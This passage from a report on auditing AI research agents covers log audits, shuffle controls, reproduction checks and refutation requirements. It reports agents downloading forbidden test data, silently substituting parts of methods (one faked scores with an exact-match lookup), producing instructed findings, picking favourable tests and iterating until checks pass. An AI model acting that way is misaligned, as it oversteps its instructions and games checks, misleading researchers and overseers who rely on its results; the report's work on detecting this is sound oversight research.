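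A newer model did much better on a narrower task. Queen and colleagues built DiscoveryAgent, a research system that saves its state after every step in records that audit agents can search. The team took 50 claims from its work on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditor using GPT-5.6-Sol found the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965 when it had access to the records and 0.268 when it did not. Flagging all 50 claims would score 0.667, which is a fairer baseline than 0.268.

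Auditors did less well with the records of two other systems. In one case, all three missed that a report had dropped a warning about using the same validation data to choose the model and to score it. The evidence was spread over several experiments. More importantly, this test only measures whether claims match the records, so if an agent ran a leaky experiment and described it accurately, every claim would still match.

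Queen's team also gave people an hour to find planted errors in a paper by DiscoveryAgent. Four people had the paper and the code, and another four also had the saved records and an audit agent. The people with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for the others. With so few people, the size of the difference is uncertain, and some of it may come from the records rather than the agent. Of the 33 problems the audit group reported, 19 did not match a planted error. Some of those may be real errors that nobody planted, and others may be false alarms.

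An audit found a serious leak in DiscoveryAgent's work on predicting how mutations affect proteins. DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data despite instructions not to. An audit agent traced some stored predictions to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The team restored an earlier state, blocked the source and repeated the later rounds. Shuffling the labels could have missed this leak, as it misses a column computed from the labels before the shuffle.

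In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for silent substitutions. Their system, ABE-Ralph, guides an agent through reproducing a published method. Before the agent starts, the system lists the components, data, baselines and measures the experiment must include. If the program runs out of memory, for example, the agent may process fewer images at a time but may not shrink the images.

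They report that 93% of 30 runs executed robustly, but only 13 runs (43%) were free of faults. Sixteen were incomplete, six changed the experiment without saying so, and five replaced an essential part of the method. Some runs had several faults. In one run, the part of the program that writes answers failed to compile, so the agent substituted a lookup of exact matches and still got the expected scores. In another, a trained model failed to download, so the agent trained one from scratch, which made the comparison invalid.

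ABE-Ralph checks the numbers against the published ones, the structure of the code, and whether the experiment's logic still tests the original claim. Removing the number check lowered the average quality score of 44.2 by only 0.7 points, while removing the logic check lowered it by 5.5. This makes sense, since code can produce the right numbers by looking them up. A run counted as free of faults if it passed ABE-Ralph's own checks, so the true number of fault-free runs may be lower than 13.

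### Rerunning compared with reading

| | Rerunning on altered data | A model reading code and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | At least one run per shuffle, seed or ablation | Calls to a language model, no training |
| False alarms | Rare if the effect is large compared with the noise | 22% to 42% of sound projects in Luo and colleagues' tests, depending on the fault |
| Errors reached | Errors that affect the score, even if nobody suspected them | Invented numbers, swapped data, missing baselines, unreported attempts |
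| Errors missed | Errors that affect the real and altered runs alike | Anything the logs omit, and flaws in data that look normal |

The two methods work well together. If an auditor suspects that feature selection used the test data, shuffling the labels before that step can confirm it. A high rate of false alarms is tolerable if a quick rerun can settle each one. Some alarms need no rerun. For example, a person can open the log and see that the agent never loaded the real dataset.

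### A budget for one result

Suppose an operator wants to check one result with 20 shuffled runs, five seeds (counting the original run), four ablations and one overlap scan. In the smaller budget below, each ablation runs once, while in the larger one every version runs with five seeds, including a baseline that the agent has already run once.

| Control | Extra runs, smaller budget | Extra runs, larger budget |
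|---|---|---|
| 20 shuffles | 20 | 20 |
| Five seeds for the new method | 4 | 4 |
| Five seeds for the baseline | 0 | 4 |
| Four ablations | 4 | 20 |
| Overlap scan | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 48 |

If a run takes ten minutes on one GPU, the smaller budget takes under five hours and the larger one takes eight. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, they cost about $9 and $16. If a run takes 350 GPU-hours, like the shortest training runs in *RLVE*, the costs rise to about $19,600 and $33,600.

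The operator can reduce this cost by doing the scan and the log audit first, because copies in the test set or a swapped dataset would make the other runs worthless. The shuffles can also stop as soon as one shuffled score matches the real one, because the smallest possible p with 20 shuffles is 1/21, or 0.048, and a single match raises it above 0.05. For a large model with a large test set, two shuffles may be enough to reveal a big leak. Using two shuffles reduces the smaller budget to ten runs, or about $7,000 at 350 processor-hours each.

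Shuffle controls take more compute when the agent selected its result from several versions. If the agent tried 40 versions and kept the best, each shuffle has to repeat all 40 and pick the best again. Twenty shuffles then take 800 runs, or about 133 hours even at ten minutes each.

### Should agents have to try to refute their own claims?

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that every non-experimental claim made with an agent's help should be accompanied by a serious attempt to refute it. Researchers always knew that such attempts were valuable, but making them took time away from writing the next paper. An agent that can produce an analysis with very little effort can try to refute it just as easily, so leaving out the attempt is harder to excuse. Fa and Culjak suggest that journals require a runnable version of each analysis and encourage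 reviewers to use their own agents to attack its main claim.

One experiment showed how easily agents produce convenient results. Two agents analyzed the same health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded using defensible methods. The first found that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 units of vitamin D (95% interval: 0.023 to 0.068 points lower). The second found no significant link.

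These results conflict less than Fa and Culjak suggest, because the second agent reported its estimate per single unit. Per 10 units, its interval runs from 0.05 points lower to 0.06 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The experiment still shows that an instruction can determine whether an agent reports a finding as significant.

They write mainly about fields such as biomedicine, where reanalysing old data can't replace a new experiment. In machine learning, the new experiment is often a training run, so an agent can do more of the refuting by itself. But it can't always do so. The key evidence in the EEG dispute came from new recordings of people looking at pictures.

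The most obvious objection to requiring refutation attempts is the amount of compute they can take. Reanalysing a table takes almost none, but some attempts take 350 processor-hours each. A requirement would have to depend on the size of the experiment, or only rich laboratories could meet it. The log audit and the overlap scan need no training, so they are reasonable minimum requirements where the logs and training data are available.

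Another objection is that agents can pass checks without properly testing their results. For example, an agent can shuffle the labels after selecting the features, or ablate a component that nobody doubted. An operator can guard against this by planting a leak in a copy of the pipeline and confirming that the agent's control detects it.

The hardest problem is that an agent can keep changing its work until the checks pass. If it tries 14 independent versions of a result with no real effect, there is about a 51% chance that at least one passes a permutation test at a threshold of 0.05. This is a realistic worry because GPT-5.2-Codex sometimes picked the most favourable test even on shuffled data. The operator should run the final controls on a fixed copy of the pipeline, record every attempt, and keep some controls hidden from the agent. Hidden controls become less useful each time the agent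 learns that it has failed, because the failure reveals something about the control.
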